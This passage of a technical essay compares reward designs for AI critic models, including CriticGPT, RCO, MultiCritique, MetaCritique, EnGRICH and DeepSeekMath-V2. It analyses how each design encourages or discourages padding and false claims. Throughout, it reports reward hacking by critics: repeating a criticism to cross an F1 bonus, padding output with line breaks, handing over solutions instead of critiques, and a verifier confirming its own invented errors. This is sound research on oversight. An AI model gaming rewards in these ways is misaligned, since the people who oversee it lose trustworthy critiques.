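The critiques may have become shorter partly because the critic stopped reporting some real errors. McAleese and colleagues report that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. In training, comments about such errors would seldom have matched a planted bug, so they would seldom have received much reward, even when they were true. This would also help explain why the critic did relatively worse on natural bugs than on planted ones.

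CriticGPT and ChatGPT began from the same checkpoint, but ChatGPT then had more training on ordinary chat preferences, which often reward length. CriticGPT may therefore look concise only because ChatGPT had become wordy. McAleese and colleagues attribute some of CriticGPT's lower comprehensiveness to its smaller amount of training. They also trained a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than that version, so the critique data did more than make the model say less. But the paper doesn't give the length of that version's critiques, or of CriticGPT's at different points in training.

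OpenAI also trained its reward model on a large amount of ordinary ChatGPT data, as much as the computing budget allowed. If those data favoured longer answers, they would have pushed the critic towards longer critiques. Either the data didn't have that effect or the rankings of critiques outweighed it.

The reward model's own view of length could be settled fairly easily. OpenAI's search picks the critique with the highest value of:

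reward + length modifier × number of highlights

If the modifier had to be well above zero for the search to pick critiques of medium length, the reward model on its own must have favoured shorter ones. If the modifier had to be negative, the reward model favoured longer ones. OpenAI hasn't published the values it used.

CriticGPT is consistent with the threshold formula, which predicts that a critic will become more selective when its raters can recognise false claims and see short critiques win. CriticGPT did become more selective, so training a critic on human preferences does not always lead to padding.

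### Where training has produced padding

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives the clearest report of a model learning to list too many criticisms, although nobody in that setting preferred length. A team at Alibaba trained a model to compare two answers, criticise them and say which was better. Part of its reward depended on how well its criticisms matched a human's, which the team first measured by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to write too many criticisms, and its training reward rose while its benchmark performance fell.

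Recall has no penalty for false claims. In the formula, b is 0, so any claim that might match a human's point is worth making. The team switched to F1, but that doesn't remove the incentive entirely. Suppose the model has made n claims, m of them matching different points among the h points in the human critique. Then:

F1 = 2m / (n + h)

Adding a claim with a chance p of matching a new point raises the expected F1 if p is greater than m / (n + h), which is half the current F1. A critic with an F1 of 0.5 therefore gains from any claim that has more than a one in four chance of matching, and a critic with a lower F1 can gain from claims that are even less likely to match.

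After longer training with F1 and with a second model that had learned to predict this part of the reward, the model learned to exploit the reward in another way, by repeating the same criticism again and again. This part of its reward kept rising, but its answers became excessively long and it got worse at choosing the better answer.

The reward rule, which gave the model a bonus if F1 was above 0.5, may explain why this worked. A critique with two correct claims out of five, when the human made three points, has an F1 of exactly 0.5 and misses the bonus. If the critic repeats one correct claim and the scorer counts it again, precision rises to 3/6 and F1 to 0.57, which earns the bonus. The team responded by telling the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. They don't report how many criticisms the model wrote at each stage, so we can't tell how quickly the problem grew.

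A direct reward for length produces cruder padding. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about charts, rewarded longer reasoning, and some models padded theirs with line breaks or repetition. This padding usually appeared early in training and could ruin the run. The researchers reduced it by giving half of the bonus once the reasoning reached 100 tokens and the rest only above a higher limit, so that the model lengthened its reasoning gradually.

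Text can get shorter during training when the reward doesn't depend on it. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the reward depended only on whether the model labelled a post correctly. Its explanations fell from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had almost no content. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that a critic rewarded only for the quality of another model's revised answers became too conservative and encouraged that model to keep its original answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't lengthen critiques in general, but it does when extra text or extra claims increase the reward.

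Some developers cap the number of suggestions a critic can make. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) limits its critic, which advises a model on multi-step tasks, to one or two suggestions at a time. According to the paper, this makes training more stable. The cap prevents the critic from raising its reward by adding more suggestions, but the critic can still make trivial suggestions or make each one wordier.

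Padding is most likely when raters or the scoring rule reward extra length or extra claims and false claims are only lightly penalized. While the Alibaba model trained on recall, it received no penalty for false claims, and it padded. Raters without a reference bug or time to check may well reward extra length or claims and let false claims through. But none of these reports shows that a human preference for length made a critic pad its critiques. To observe that, a developer would have to train a critic on ordinary ratings and count its words, claims and false claims at regular intervals. A rise in words alone would suggest that the critic was earning a length bonus by rewording, while a rise in false claims would mean that its raters weren't catching them.

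## Critics trained on preferred critiques and critics trained on useful ones

A developer can train a critic by having a model revise an answer using each critique, then rewarding the critic when the revision is better than the original. Nobody has to score the critiques themselves, so a long list of complaints isn't rewarded just for looking thorough.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, compared this reward with the more usual one for critiques that a judge prefers. Critics trained on refinements led to clearly better answers, but people liked the two kinds of critique almost equally, so their opinion of a critique was a poor guide to how much it would help.

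### Two rewards for the same critics

Yu and colleagues started from five language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and trained each as a critic in two ways. In both, the starting model wrote four critiques of every answer in the training data.

In the first method, Direct Preferences of Critique Optimization (DPCO), a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judges the critiques in pairs and picks the better one. The critic learns from these choices through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely without a separate reward model.

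The second method is Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO):

1. The model that wrote the answer receives one of the critiques and writes five refinements.
2. Qwen compares each refinement with the original answer twice, swapping their order. A refinement scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.
3. The average of the ten scores is the critique's utility.
4. Training makes critiques with high utility more likely.

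In symbols, the utility of a critique c of an answer y₀ is the chance that a refinement y written with its help beats y₀. With M refinements:

CU(c) = P(y preferred to y₀) ≈ (score of y₁ + … + score of y_M) / M

Suppose two of the five refinements win both comparisons, one wins once and ties once, one ties twice, and one loses twice. The ten scores add up to 2 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0 = 6.5, so the critique's utility is 0.65.

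Training then aims for this rule:

new probability of c ∝ old probability of c × exp(CU(c) / β)

Yu and colleagues set β to 0.1. If two critiques of the same answer have utilities of 0.65 and 0.35, training should make the first e³, or about 20, times as likely relative to the second as it was before. Models often improve an answer when asked to revise it without any critique. RCO gives the critic no credit for that improvement, because only differences in utility between critiques of the same answer count.

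DPCO instructed its judge not to be influenced by length and to focus on the suggestions for improvement. But thoroughness was one of the six criteria in the instructions, so the judge had a reason to favour critiques that covered more ground.

### Better answers after RCO

Yu and colleagues tested the critics on 2,500 new prompts, with GPT-4 judging whether the refinements beat the original answers. They also measured how often refinements were correct on standard benchmarks, where the judge's taste matters much less. These are the results with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct as the critic, in percent:

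| | Original answer | Revised without a critique | Untrained critic | DPCO | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique utility | – | 72.6 | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17.1 | 22.9 | 25.4 | 21.9 | 32.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 42.1 | 54.4 | 58.1 | 60.8 | 71.0 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 52.5 | 54.8 | 59.4 | 59.2 | 67.7 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 35.8 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 39.0 | 41.1 |

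Measured by critique utility, the DPCO critic was hardly better than no critic, and on MATH it was slightly worse. The judge that trained it had the correct answers to the mathematics problems, so a lack of answers can't explain the poor result there.

LLaMA-3-8B was DPCO's worst case, though. DPCO made little or no difference to the two Llama 2 critics, and it raised the utility of the weakest critic, UltraCM-13B, from 63.6 to 73.8. So training on preferred critiques can help a poor critic. But RCO did better than DPCO with all five critics, by 4.6 to 11.4 points.

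Some of RCO's lead may come from its training objective rather than its use of refinements. DPO uses only which of two critiques won, while RCO also uses how much their utilities differ. Training a critic with DPO on critiques ranked by their refinements would separate the two explanations, but Yu and colleagues don't report doing this. They did try to make the comparison fair by training DPCO on five times as many answers, since RCO needs far more judgments per answer.

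The choice of judge made little difference to RCO. Utility was 84.7 with GPT-4o in place of Qwen, and 82.6 with the untrained critic as its own judge. Even with PairRM, which picked the better answer only 54.2% of the time on a standard test, the trained critic had a utility of 77.5.

### People liked the DPCO critiques

Three PhD students compared critiques of 200 answers and, separately, the refinements that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat wrote from them. The table gives RCO's lead over each alternative, meaning the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost:

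| RCO compared with | Lead on critiques | Lead on refinements |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaMA-3-8B | 31.0 | 22.5 |
| DPCO | 8.5 | 20.5 |
| Untrained LLaMA-3-70B | 50.5 | 19.5 |

RCO's lead on critiques was much smaller over DPCO than over the other two, so people apparently liked DPCO's critiques best of those three, though they never compared the three directly. But DPCO's refinements lost to RCO's by about as much as the others did, so the critique results alone would make DPCO look closer to RCO than its refinements were.

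With 200 answers, each lead has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 12 points, so the 8.5-point lead on critiques could be chance, but the 20.5-point lead on refinements almost certainly isn't. The similar leads on refinements don't prove that the three alternatives were equally useful, because 200 answers are too few to detect a modest difference between them.

RCO's advantage over DPCO came mostly from mathematics and code, where its refinements led by 37.5 and 52.5 points. In dialogue, people preferred both DPCO's critiques and the resulting refinements. In question answering, they slightly preferred DPCO's critiques but RCO's refinements. Each task had only 40 answers, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

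The students also agreed more often on refinements, with any two giving the same verdict on 73.5–79.5% of refinements but only 58.5–63% of critiques. Rewarding refinements may therefore give a critic more consistent training data, whether or not raters are biased towards length.

The students' instructions also differed. They had to ignore length when judging refinements, but the instructions for critiques didn't mention length and asked which was more "accurate, thorough, clear and constructive". This difference may have helped DPCO, but nobody tested this.

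### Thorough analysis, vague advice

When the students preferred a critique, they chose accuracy, thoroughness, clarity or constructiveness as the main reason. Yu and colleagues conclude from these choices and from reading examples that DPCO's critiques were often richer and more thorough but made vaguer suggestions. Some were wrong or criticised the wrong thing. In one case, the DPCO critic had to assess a summary but criticised the news article instead. They judged RCO's critiques to be more accurate and to give steps that a model could follow.

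Yu and colleagues didn't count words, claims or real faults, so their study can't show whether DPCO taught the critics to pad their critiques. Their published examples give some idea of what went wrong.

One question was what a steel rocking chair is made of, and the answer was only that steel is used to make chairs. The DPCO critique was a vague complaint that the answer lacked evidence and nuance, with a suggestion to cite academic studies. The refined answer followed this suggestion by citing an unnamed study from a materials science journal, which Yu and colleagues treat as a hallucination.

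Another problem asked how many grams of crisps someone could eat with 200 calories left in the day. A 300-gram bag contains 1,250 calories, so the answer is 48 grams. The original program assumed four grams per calorie and gave 800 grams. The DPCO critique called this conversion irrelevant but suggested a formula that gives 4 grams, which is also wrong. The program revised after that critique gives 1,500 grams, or five bags. The RCO critique said that the problem provides no such conversion and referred to the calories per serving, and the program revised after it gives the correct answer of 48 grams.

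The RCO critiques still contained some padding and false claims. In the crisps example, both critiques also objected that the program computes the maximum amount the person can eat, which is what the question asks for. The refinement based on the RCO critique made no change in response to that objection.

The Koldskål recipe from CriticEval is a similar case. The original answer gives quantities for nearly all its ingredients, but both critiques say it gives none. DPCO's critique also wrongly says that the dish contains pickled vegetables, and the refinement includes them. RCO's critique correctly describes a sour milk dish, and its refinement is at least a dessert. The students preferred RCO's critique mainly for its accuracy, even though it is wrong about the quantities.

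### False claims that cost the critic little

These examples point to a weakness in critique utility, which penalises a false claim only if the claim makes the refinement worse and the judge notices. A nitpick or repeated point carries no penalty if the model does not act on it.

Suppose a critique describes a real fault and has a utility of 0.9. The critic adds a false claim, and the model acts on it in one refinement out of five. Suppose those refinements beat the original only half the time. The utility then falls to:

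0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

That penalty is smaller than the sampling error. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, estimating a utility of 0.9 from five refinements gives a standard error of about 0.13. Over thousands of examples the critic should still learn to avoid such claims, but it gets no training signal against harmless ones.

Length bias can also return through the refinement. If the judge prefers longer answers, a critic can raise its reward by asking for more detail. Suppose an answer is already good, so a sensible refinement ties with it and the critique's utility is 0.5. If a longer but no better refinement wins 60% of the time, a critique that requests more detail has a utility of 0.6. With β at 0.1, training should multiply the odds of that critique, relative to one that requests no changes, by e, or about 2.7.

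Qwen was instructed not to let length influence its judgments of refinements, but for dialogue and question answering it was also instructed to consider depth and level of detail. This could lead to padded answers, as in the rocking chair example. The question needs only a one-word answer, but after the RCO critique suggested adding the type of steel and the manufacturing process, the answer grew from 9 words to about 100. The refinement from DPCO's critique was slightly shorter but also padded.

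This can't explain all of RCO's advantage, because length alone doesn't make answers pass more tests or reach more correct solutions. The gains on mathematics are large, but the gain on short Python programs is under two points over the untrained critic, so the evidence for code is weaker than the 52.5-point lead in human ratings suggests.

### Using refinements to filter preferences

A developer can also keep training on preferred critiques but discard preferences that the refinements contradict. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called MultiCritique that does this.

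MultiCritique starts with critiques from four language models. Each critique is a list of separate complaints about an answer. GPT-4 checks every complaint and rates the severity of any flaw in it. A critique's total is the sum of these ratings, and two critiques form a training pair only if their totals differ by more than 5. Every flawed complaint therefore counts against a critique, which is not the case on OpenAI's form for CriticGPT.

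GPT-4 can misjudge which complaints are flawed, so the researchers filter the critique pairs. Each of four models with about 7 billion parameters revises the answer eight times using the preferred critique and eight times using the rejected one. A reward model scores the 32 revisions per critique, except in mathematics, where the researchers check whether the final answers are right. They keep a pair only if the preferred critique led to better revisions on average. They train a reward model for critiques on the remaining 19,700 pairs, then use its scores to train the critic.

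GPT-4 rated the critics on CriticEval from 1 to 10, using human-revised references:

| Critic | Quality of critiques | Quality of refinements | Correct refinements in mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.71 | 5.78 | 19.33% |
| Trained on all pairs | 4.84 | 5.99 | 18.79% |
| Trained on filtered pairs | 6.07 | 6.33 | 19.26% |

Without the filter, reinforcement learning made the critiques worse. Lan and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The decline suggests that GPT-4's preferences were unreliable, even though it had checked each complaint separately and had the other models' critiques for comparison. The filter also reduces the number of pairs, but that alone would hardly improve the critic.

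Training on filtered pairs raised GPT-4's rating of critiques in three of the four mathematics and coding settings, but the last column shows that the refinements were no more often correct than before reinforcement learning. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the instability of the measure. Alternatively, the critiques may have become more like the references without becoming more useful, which would be the same gap that Yu and colleagues found between liked and helpful critiques.

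### Critics rewarded by tests and exact answers

If software can check the refinement, no judge is needed, so a preference for long answers can't affect the reward. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic this way in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. Their critic, based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, criticises a program. An unchanged copy of Qwen2.5-Coder then revises the program, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the new version passes every test and 0 otherwise.

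Before this, the critic learned to imitate critiques that the model had written with hints from the test results. For programs that passed, the hints encouraged concise positive feedback, so the critic saw examples of saying little when there was little to say. The results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, are shares of all problems:

| Critic | Solved after revision | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
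|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The last column gives indirect evidence about hallucinated problems. A critic that invents a fault in a correct program can cause the reviser to break it. Only 7.88% of the programs were correct to begin with, and the reviser broke about 38% of those after getting the imitating critic's advice. After reinforcement learning, the figure fell to about 11%. The critic also helped fix more wrong programs, so it didn't improve simply by saying less.

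Xie and colleagues can't conclude from this column that the critic made fewer false claims. The reviser may have ignored false claims, or broken a program while following good advice. The column also omits false claims about programs that were already wrong.

The improvement also depended partly on the reviser, since a critic can learn which advice works on one model and be less useful to another. With GPT-4o writing and revising the programs, the trained critic raised the share of CodeContests problems solved from 20.6% to 23.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o solved 33.4% with the trained critic and 35.4% with the untrained one.

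Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, used exact answers to mathematics problems. Their critic earns 1 point for correctly judging whether a solution is right. If it correctly judges a solution to be wrong, it also earns the share of eight refinements that reach the right answer:

reward = correct verdict (1 or 0) + λ × share of correct refinements

The refinement term is always 0 when the original solution is right, so a critic that invents a fault there can only lose its point for the verdict. This closes one of the gaps in critique utility. But once the critic has correctly rejected a wrong solution, an additional false complaint still matters only if it misleads the reviser.

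The accuracy of a critic's verdicts is a poor measure of how useful its critiques are. After imitation training, a critic built on Qwen2.5-14B correctly judged 80.6% of solutions to recent competition problems, up from 51.8%, but solutions refined with its help were correct 15.0% of the time, compared with 14.5% before. Tang and colleagues found that the critiques often located an error but then made vague suggestions or restated the problem. DPCO's critiques had a similar defect, although the Qwen-based critic was not trained on anyone's preferences.

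Reinforcement learning with both rewards raised the share of correct refinements to 21.2%. Most of the improvement came from the verdict reward, since a critic trained for just as long on verdicts alone reached 19.6%. On two other sets of problems, the refinement reward added 1.3 and 2.1 points, but both sets are small, so these gains are weak evidence at best.

The critics' average output also grew, from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for the critic based on Qwen and from 3,000 to 8,000 for one based on a reasoning model. A preference for length cannot explain this growth, because no person or judge scored the text. The critics also became better at finding the first wrong step in a solution, so at least some of the extra text was probably useful.

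These counts cover the critic's whole output, but the reviser sees only the suggestions, not the reasoning before them. A critic can reason for thousands of tokens and still write a short critique. Tang and colleagues describe the critiques as increasingly detailed but don't report the lengths of the reasoning and suggestions separately. Their result shows that a reward based on correct answers doesn't keep output short, but it doesn't show that such a reward leads to padding.

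Several recent critics for code are rewarded only for their verdict. *Critique-Coder* (2025) gives 1 point when the critic's conclusion matches the truth, and *SWE-Critix* (2026) gives +1 or −1 depending on whether a yes-or-no verdict agrees with the tests. Such a reward neither encourages nor discourages nitpicks, because it doesn't depend on the rest of the text. In *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026), the model that receives the critic's short feedback uses it only when the critic's predictions agree with the test results. This reduces the harm a mistaken critic can do in training, but a correct prediction can still accompany a wrong explanation.

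### Helping a model and helping a person

A reviser only has to use a critique to produce a better answer, while a human rater has to decide whether the criticised answer is any good. The rater therefore needs to know where the fault is and why it is a fault.

A critic rewarded for the quality of the revised solution can skip the criticism and supply the correct solution itself. The reviser copies it, and the critic gets full reward regardless of how well it critiqued the original. To guard against this, Tang and colleagues removed examples that gave away the answer from the data before the imitation stage. A person who can't solve the problem gains little from being given a solution, because checking it may be as hard as checking the original.

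This reward also tends to miss flaws that the reviser can't repair. A critic that correctly points one out earns little, because the refinement is no better. Those may be the flaws that people most need to hear about. A stronger reviser would help, but it might also repair the answer without a critique. When LLaMA-3-70B revised its own answers without critiques, the revisions beat the originals 87.5% of the time. The figure was 89.1% with critiques from the RCO version of LLaMA-3-8B, and only 82.2% with critiques from the DPCO version.

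Neither critique utility nor a test suite charges the critic for the time a person would spend on nitpicks that the reviser ignores.

Some of Yu and colleagues' results do suggest that the skills overlap. RCO raised LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 69.7% to 77.6% on RewardBench, a standard test of judges, while DPCO lowered it to 65.6%. People also preferred RCO's critiques to the untrained model's. However, the critic and reviser models were small and are now old, and nobody measured whether the critiques helped people judge answers. Researchers could test this by giving raters critiques from both kinds of critic and a fixed amount of time to judge answers whose faults the researchers know, then counting how many faults the raters confirm and how many false claims they accept.

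## Checking claims one by one and choosing the length of a critique

Most of the rewards described so far give a single score to a whole critique, or to the answer it leads to, so a critique that finds a serious bug can score well even if it also contains nitpicks. One remedy is to score each claim separately, including nitpicks and hallucinated problems. Another is to accept that longer critiques catch more bugs and let the developer choose the length explicitly, so that it depends less on raters' preferences.

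### One flaw per critique

Claims are easiest to score one by one if people write them separately. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had labelers write a separate critique for each flaw they saw in a summary of one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, and the whole critique is one sentence saying that the setting is a video game. Labelers then answered yes or no to whether critiques written by a model were valid and helpful.

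A yes-or-no label on one flaw leaves less room for length bias. Extra words might still make a complaint look weightier, but there is no other complaint in the critique to make up for a false one. The model also learned to predict these labels, which gave every critique a helpfulness score:

helpfulness = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

To test whether such critiques help people, Saunders and colleagues had labelers find as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone. Others saw eight critiques sampled from the model, without duplicates and sorted by helpfulness score, and could adopt or edit any of them. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their writer had hidden on purpose, much like the reference bugs in CriticGPT's training data. The writers of these misleading summaries later judged what the labelers had found:

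| Misleading summaries | Labelers alone | Labelers with model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The last row is calculated from the two rows above it, assuming both cover the same critiques. Precision hardly changed, but labelers made more claims, so the number of false ones rose by about 70%. Labelers made roughly two more valid critiques for every extra invalid one. Across all the summaries, the biggest increase was in minor errors, although labelers also found more major and critical ones.

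Labeling flaws separately doesn't settle how many to report. The labelers saw up to eight critiques because the researchers chose to sample eight. If a developer rewarded a critic only for the helpfulness of each critique, the critic could name the same obvious flaw every time. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to imitate people, without reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how reliable these labels would be if a critic learned to exploit them.

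Their model also had to produce a critique even when the summary was perfect, so they trained it to judge whether a summary has any flaw. A developer can use that judgement to decide whether to request a critique.

### Splitting a finished critique into claims

Most critics write several comments at once, so someone has to separate the claims afterwards. *The Critique of Critique* automates this with a method called MetaCritique, which uses GPT-4 for every step:

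1. GPT-4 writes its own answer to the question and its own critique of the answer under review. These serve as references.
2. It splits both the critique under test and the reference critique into the smallest statements that make sense by themselves.
3. For precision, it decides whether each statement in the critique under test is factual, using the reference answer as a guide.
4. For recall, it decides whether the critique under test contains or implies each statement in the reference critique.

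F1 then combines the two shares. The researchers tried the method on 100 answers from reasoning, summarising and similar tasks. Each answer had one critique by a person and two by language models. Postgraduate students and GPT-4 judged whether the same statements were true or false, and they agreed on 85–89% of them. For comparison, another student rejudged 100 of the statements and agreed with the first students on 85–90%. Without the reference answer, GPT-4's accuracy on precision fell by 3 points for human critiques and 6 for model critiques.

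MetaCritique's scores also correlated much more strongly with the students' overall scores than GPT-4's direct ratings of critiques from 1 to 7 did. For critiques by language models, the correlation was 0.89 for MetaCritique and 0.39 for the direct ratings. However, the students' scores were based on the same references and split statements that MetaCritique used. If GPT-4 had dropped a claim while splitting a critique, or left a real fault out of its reference, both scores would contain the same mistake and the correlation would not reveal it.

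The researchers had two people rate each of these steps. The references got about 6.5 out of 7, and the splitting got 6.6 to 6.8. These ratings are high, but they don't measure how often a claim is left out or split in two.

The way a critique is split into statements affects its precision. Suppose a critique's only complaint is invented, so its precision should be 0. The critique also mentions that the function takes a file path and returns a file object. If GPT-4 counts these remarks as two more statements, both are factual and precision becomes 2/3. A critic trained on this score could raise it by describing the answer at length or by adding true nitpicks.

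Recall depends on what the reference includes. The researchers used MetaCritique to rank several critics, with people among them:

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTO-J | 76.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8 | 64.3 | 68.7 |
| UltraCM | 73.6 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| People | 83.2 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| SelFee | 69.6 | 51.1 | 54.2 |

Human critiques had the highest precision but ranked fourth out of five on F1. In the test data, they contained 3.3 statements on average, compared with 7.0 in GPT-4's references and 8.1 in critiques by language models, so it was hard for them to cover everything in the references. The people may have missed faults that mattered, or GPT-4 may have filled its references with minor points. In the second case, MetaCritique is also biased toward long critiques, even though nobody rated the critiques for thoroughness.

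The researchers acknowledge that recall works poorly for creative tasks, because good suggestions for a story can differ completely and no reference can list them all. They also left out tasks such as writing code, where finding an error may require running a program.

### Matching claims to a person's critique

A reference written by a person avoids some of these problems. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques to train and evaluate a model that compares two answers, explains its comparison and picks the better one. If training rewards only the model's choice, a worthless explanation can earn full reward, because even a random guess is right half the time.

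Their measure of critique quality works like this:

1. GPT-5.5 turns a person's written feedback into a checklist, usually of three to seven points.
2. Without seeing the checklist, GPT-5.5 extracts every claim from the model's critique and gives a word-for-word quotation for each. The instructions forbid it to correct mistakes or drop weak claims, and repeated claims stay in.
3. GPT-5.5 compares every claim with every point on the checklist and scores how well they match, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.
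4. A program pairs claims with points to make the total as high as possible, using each claim and each point at most once.

If M is the total of the matches, a is the number of claims and h is the number of points on the checklist:

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

The quotations make it harder for GPT-5.5 to invent claims during extraction. The instructions exclude introductions that don't evaluate anything, so plain descriptions of the answer should get no credit. Repetition lowers the score. Suppose a critique makes four claims, two of which fully match points on a four-point checklist. Its F1 is 4/8, or 0.5. If it repeats one of its claims, it has five claims but M stays at 2, so F1 falls to 4/9, or 0.44.

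F1 also falls to 0.44 if the fifth claim identifies a real fault that the person didn't mention. People tend to make fewer comments than models do, so a thorough critic could lose points for correct claims.

The F1 scores were low in absolute terms. A 12-billion-parameter model trained with the full EnGRICH method scored 19.4 out of 100, compared with 15.0 when Li and colleagues removed the reward for critique quality. A critique scores about 20 if it makes six claims and only one matches a point on a four-point checklist. The models may have missed most of the person's reasons or added many of their own, and F1 alone doesn't show which.

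The training reward is different and has a larger gap. A model called a rubric generator reads the two answers and lists one to five important points that a good critique should cover. It learns to do this from 12,000 pairs of answers that come with human critiques, and continues learning on 48,000 pairs that have none. Another model labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the reward for critique quality is:

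q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

This reward counts only when the model also picks the better answer. Suppose a critique matches three of five points, misses one and gets one wrong. Then q is 6/9, or about 0.67. If the model guesses at the missing point, q rises to 0.8 when the guess is right and falls to 0.6 when wrong. Guessing therefore raises q on average if the chance of being right is above one in three.

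A claim about anything outside the rubric has no effect on q. The critique in this example could add ten invented faults unrelated to the five points, and q would still be 0.67. However, the instructions ask for a concise analysis of important strengths and weaknesses, and Li and colleagues report that critiques from a smaller model trained in the same way were about as long as those from other training methods. So ignoring claims outside the rubric apparently didn't lead to much longer critiques in this experiment. They don't report how many of those claims were false, and they acknowledge that the method doesn't rule out reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

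### Checking whether a reported error exists

A checker does not need a complete list of faults if it looks at the criticised answer and decides whether each reported fault is there. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built such a checker for mathematical proofs.

They began with a verifier, which is a critic that reads a proof, summarises its errors and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Experts had scored the training proofs on the same scale. If the verifier gives a score of s′ and the experts gave s, the reward is:

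R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward depends only on the score the verifier gives. The verifier can correctly give a flawed proof 0.5, justify that score with an error that doesn't exist, and still earn the full reward. The code critics that learn only from their verdicts have the same weakness.

To close this gap, Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis. It checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score, then rates the analysis 0, 0.5 or 1. The meta-verifier learned from analyses that mathematicians had rated in the same way. The new reward multiplies the two ratings (and a check on the format):

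R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

An analysis with an invented error but the right score now earns nothing if the meta-verifier rates it 0. Checking the justification also guards against some nitpicks, such as when the verifier calls a proof fatally flawed because of a missing detail. The error is real, but it doesn't justify a score of 0.

The reward doesn't encourage long lists either. One real and fatal error is enough to justify a score of 0, and every additional claim is another chance for the meta-verifier to find a mistake in the critique. This could discourage true findings, because a verifier that has already reported one fatal error gains little by reporting another that is less certain. The omission hardly affects whether the proof gets the right score, but a person who wants to repair the proof needs to know about all of its errors.

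With the meta-verifier in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs were as accurate as before. But both quality figures came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to get high scores from it, so part of the improvement could come from false claims that the meta-verifier doesn't detect. An independent count of false claims by mathematicians would settle this, but Shao and colleagues don't report one.

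Shao and colleagues later used repeated checks to label new proofs without people. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the model makes several separate checks of every analysis that reports errors. An analysis counts only if most of its checks confirm it. The proof then gets the lowest score from any analysis, if enough analyses with that score pass the checks. If no check confirms an error, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases are sent to experts or dropped from the data. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't say how often.

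Voting reduces random mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose a single check wrongly confirms an invented error 20% of the time. If the checks are independent, a majority of five will wrongly confirm it only about 6% of the time, and more checks would lower this further. But if one invented error in ten looks right to the checker every time, at least 10% will be confirmed no matter how many checks it makes. This matters here because the improved verifier also learned to do the meta-verifier's job, so the same model can report an error and then confirm it.

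Mathematicians outside this loop graded the finished system's best proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition and gave them 118 points out of 120, so proofs the system judged correct usually were. This is stronger evidence about missed errors than about invented ones. On invented errors, Shao and colleagues report only that when the system failed to solve a problem completely, it typically identified the genuine faults in its own proof.

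### How OpenAI set the length of a critique

None of these methods determines how long a critique should be. McAleese and colleagues handled length separately for CriticGPT, using a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs after training and does not change the critic.

The search makes the critic add comments by forcing it to highlight more passages:

1. The program starts the critique with the marker that opens a highlight, so the critic has to choose a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
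2. The reward model scores all four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the signal that ended each of these critiques, along with any last paragraph that has no highlight. It then adds the opening marker again, which forces another comment. The critic continues each critique in four different ways, producing eight new ones.
4. The program again keeps the best two and extends them, until it has completed four rounds.
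5. It compares the critiques from all the rounds and picks a winner.

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, for a total of 28 candidates. These include the short critiques from the early rounds, which can still be chosen if the later comments add nothing. The selection rule mentioned earlier picks the candidate with the highest total of its reward-model score plus the length modifier times its number of highlighted passages.

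Suppose three of the candidates have 2, 4 and 6 highlighted passages, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3. The table gives their totals for three settings of the modifier, with the winner in bold:

| Passages | Reward-model score | Modifier 0 | Modifier 0.15 | Modifier 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **1.4** | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | **2.1** |

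Going from two passages to four lowers the reward by 0.2 points, so the four-passage critique scores higher than the two-passage one when the modifier is above 0.1. Going from four to six lowers the reward by another 0.5 points, so the six-passage critique scores highest when the modifier is above 0.25.

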